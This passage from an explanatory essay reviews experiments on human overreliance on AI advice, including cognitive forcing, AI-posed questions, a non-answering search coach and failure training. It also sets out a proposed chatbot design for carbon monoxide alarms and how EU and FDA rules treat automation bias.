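The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better. Results were similar across the three designs. People who decided before seeing the AI's answer were presumably right at first about as often as the people without AI, so many of them must have dropped a correct answer after seeing the AI's, as Holbrook's drone operators did.

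Forcing barely changed accuracy across all questions, which suggests that it lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about four times in five, and most current chatbots would exceed that on everyday questions. The calculation relies on rounded averages, and the five-point drop may be due to chance.

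Users found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use them could be due to chance. The correlation between users' ratings and their performance was clearer, as people resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing reduced how often participants followed wrong suggestions, from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy such thinking more and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop could be chance. The researchers conclude that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively). The gap appeared mainly on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement.

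The people who enjoyed thinking also liked forcing less, and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. If a product let people turn forcing off, some of the people forcing helped most might be the first to do so.

### When forcing fails

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among people with a low need for cognition. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong AI answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. Giving people something they can check may therefore help more than making them work harder, as the results for mazes with a drawn route also suggested.

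Deciding before seeing the AI's advice protects people only if their first answer is better than the AI's wrong one. Someone woken by a carbon monoxide alarm might guess that the battery is flat, and then read the same explanation from a chatbot. The agreement would feel like confirmation, although both answers could be wrong because neither took into account the person's headache, a possible symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning.

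Deciding first could also increase underreliance, because people who have committed to an answer may want to defend it. This may partly explain why the self-rated experts in Wolczynski's experiment and many of Kopka's participants resisted good advice, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice before deciding.

A compulsory wait gives people time to form a view before accepting the advice, but they may spend that time looking at something else. The delay is also dangerous when the right advice is to leave the house.

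### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with about 200 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. Some saw an ordinary explanation from the AI, some saw it reframed as a question, and others had no help. People who saw the question were best at recognising flawed statements, and it also made them keener to verify the information.

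Suppose the argument is that an alarm's battery must be low because the alarm stopped when somebody opened a window. A useful question would be "Would fresh air revive a weak battery?" A person can answer that without knowing how the alarm works, and the answer shows the flaw in the argument.

But the AI's question has to be about the right thing. If a model has just given the battery as the cause, it is unlikely to produce a question that undermines that explanation. In Danry's experiment, the flaws were in the reasoning shown on the screen, but here the user may never have mentioned the headache.

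The subject of the question matters too. In Zheng's experiment, clarifying questions about users' preferences made people examine the answer less. Such questions may just make the answer feel more personal, whereas questions about the claim direct attention to the evidence.

Another approach puts criticism beside the AI's suggestions. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposed that AI act as a "provocateur" that critiques a person's work. In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues tried this with 24 people who used an AI tool to draw up shortlists, a task similar to choosing which flats to view. The tool suggested factors for ranking the options. In one version, each factor came with a "provocation", a note of up to two sentences about its risks, limitations or biases.

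The notes prompted some participants to think critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. How people experienced them depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, how responsible they felt, and whether the note gave them something to act on. This last factor fits what Zheng found about specific errors and vague suspicions. The study can't show whether such notes reduce overreliance, because it was small and a shortlist has no single right answer.

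In its design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, Microsoft recommends placing questions beside AI output and cites Danry's experiment. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### A search assistant that wouldn't answer

A chatbot that coached people in judging sources did little to improve their answers to health questions. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 people one of three questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps jet lag, or whether traction helps lower back pain. Only melatonin works. One group had a page of ordinary search results. Another also had an AI overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The last group had the wrong overview and the chatbot, which wouldn't answer the health question itself.

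| | Results only | Wrong AI overview | Wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among those who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Results opened, averaged over everyone | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The incorrect overview cut accuracy by almost 23 points and left confidence practically unchanged. The group with the coach did nine points better than the group with the overview alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

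People with the coach scored almost 14 points lower than those who had only search results. The difference missed statistical significance only because Bink and colleagues had set a strict threshold to account for testing four hypotheses, so their claim that the two groups matched is too generous to the coach.

The researchers also report no clear difference in the number of results people viewed, but their averages appear to leave out everyone who opened nothing, since dividing the 311 clicks by the 166 people who clicked gives the overall average they report. When the clicks are averaged over all participants, as in the last row of the table, people with the coach opened fewer than half as many results as people with only the search page, although the coach was meant to encourage checking.

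Nearly everyone given the coach used it, usually before searching, and their conversations averaged about three minutes. The researchers had expected the whole study to take seven minutes and paid everyone £1, so time with the coach probably replaced time spent reading. Some participants wanted an answer, including one who told the coach, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you", but others liked being made to think.

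People also seemed to prefer a "yes". They answered the melatonin question correctly 89.4% of the time, even though most of them had an overview that wrongly said "no", but were correct only 41.7% of the time for antioxidants and 32.6% for traction. Among search results whose text gave only a "yes" or only a "no", 96.9% of first clicks went to a "yes". The "yes" results were about twice as common, which explains only part of the imbalance. If the same preference applies to hazards, "Is it safe to go back to bed?" is a worse question to search for than "Could this be carbon monoxide?"

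The coach might still have taught people something useful for later searches, which a single session couldn't show.

### Practising with failures

People can also prepare before they need advice by practising with a system that fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it missed two of ten faults during training.

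In the main test, the aid first missed a fault after nine correct alerts. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault later, the rates were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first group had by then experienced a real failure.

The practice did not reduce commission errors. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the two groups did equally badly. Those who followed it had generally checked less during earlier faults, looking at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the mistake. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Some of them may have shown the strong form of automation bias, though others may have misread the evidence.

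An earlier experiment by the same group had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. Both studies were very small, but together they suggest that people learn to distrust the specific function that failed. Someone who has caught a chatbot making up a book title may therefore be no more careful about its advice on alarms. Practice for safety questions would need to include false reassurance and answers that leave out an important symptom.

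*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since Skitka's training also reduced commission errors without eliminating them. Showing people too many failures could also make them reluctant to use a good system, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments.

It is unclear how much of this would transfer to the public. Bahner's students attended two four-hour sessions and received €40, while a new chatbot user might tolerate a two-minute practice round. Bink's coach was closer to an AI-literacy lesson that people might get, and it didn't make participants check more during that session.

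### Keeping friction for serious questions

An airline can require its pilots to use a checklist, but a consumer can switch to a chatbot that answers immediately. Paying people and giving them instant feedback also made them more careful in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but a chatbot can't do that for most hazards. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

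A 30-second forced wait is easily worth it on a serious question with $50,000 at stake, but probably not on a minor one with $40 at stake, to use the earlier figures. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and forcing cuts acceptance of its wrong answers from 64% to 48%, as in the meal experiment. Suppose also that everyone who rejects a wrong answer avoids the harm. Forcing would then prevent $160 of expected harm on the serious question (0.02 × 0.16 × $50,000) and about 13 cents on the minor one.

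The bigger problem with unnecessary friction is that it drives people away. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot 100 questions a year, one of which is serious, and 400 of them would switch to a chatbot without pauses if every answer involved one. If the chatbot instead paused on 80% of serious questions and 4% of ordinary ones, only 50 would leave.

| Where the pause appears | People who stay | Serious questions with a pause | Ordinary questions with a pause |
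|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 600 | 600 | 59,400 |
| Selected questions | 950 | 760 | 3,762 |

The selective version covers more of the serious questions, even though it misses a fifth of those it receives. But five in six of its pauses are still unnecessary, because ordinary questions are much more common. People who get used to clicking through unnecessary pauses may click through a necessary one without thinking.

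The hard part is therefore choosing when to make the user pause. Buçinca and colleagues suggest taking the AI's uncertainty into account, but that would miss mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, such as attributing an alarm to its battery when it has detected gas. It is safer to decide by the subject of the question, so that questions about alarms, gas, chest pain or swallowed chemicals could prompt a check however confident the model is.

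Like a doubt cue, a pause belongs before reassurance and not before an urgent warning.

### A forced check for the carbon monoxide alarm

A chatbot could apply this to the person whose alarm stopped after they opened a window. When they ask whether they can go back to bed, it would first tell everyone to go outside and call the emergency services from there. It would then ask whether anyone has a headache, dizziness or nausea, and whether the alarm gave four short beeps at a time. It would not explain the alarm until the user had answered.

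Unlike in Buçinca's decide-first design, the user reports what they have observed, not what they think is wrong. A sleepy person will probably guess that it's the battery, and stating that guess might make them more attached to it. Asking about symptoms instead prompts them to mention the headache, which they might never have connected with the alarm.

Even if the user reports no symptoms when questioned, the chatbot should leave the all-clear to the responders, in line with CPSC's advice. A user who has just answered questions might examine a reassuring reply less closely, as Zheng's participants did. A user who wants to go back to bed may also deny having a headache.

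Going by the fire-service figures, the design would send people outside needlessly about twice for every necessary trip. That is still a good trade, but someone whose alarm chirps once a minute may find the response absurd and ask another chatbot. The beep question could help if the designers allowed a different reply for a clear low-battery signal with no symptoms, though they would have to accept that some people will misreport the beeps. Only a trial could show whether users would go outside or just close the app.

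### What the rules require

Two official texts name automation bias, but neither requires consumer chatbots to include checks like these. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on their output. An overseer might be a bank employee who reviews an AI's credit assessments, but not a parent asking a chatbot about a rash. A general chatbot also doesn't normally become a high-risk system just because someone asks it a dangerous question.

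Article 14 doesn't apply to these systems yet, either. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products is now 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

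The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software for patients differently from software for professionals. Under an exemption that Congress created in 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, explains this exemption. The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as the law firm Cooley describes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and issued the current version on 29 January.

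FDA cites automation bias as a reason for this condition. It says the bias increases in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information, so it doesn't consider software for time-critical decisions eligible for the exemption. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use the exemption either, and FDA regards it as a device.

That gives patients more formal protection than it gives professionals. However, FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements for some software, based on its understanding of the risks, and the guidance isn't binding. Whether a product is a device also depends on its intended use, so the rules may not cover a general chatbot even if many people ask it about their symptoms. A question about a faulty heater may not count as medical at all.

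FDA recommends that software for healthcare professionals point out relevant unknowns in its output, such as missing patient information. The same practice would probably help consumers more, because they are less likely than doctors to know what to ask about a symptom such as a headache.
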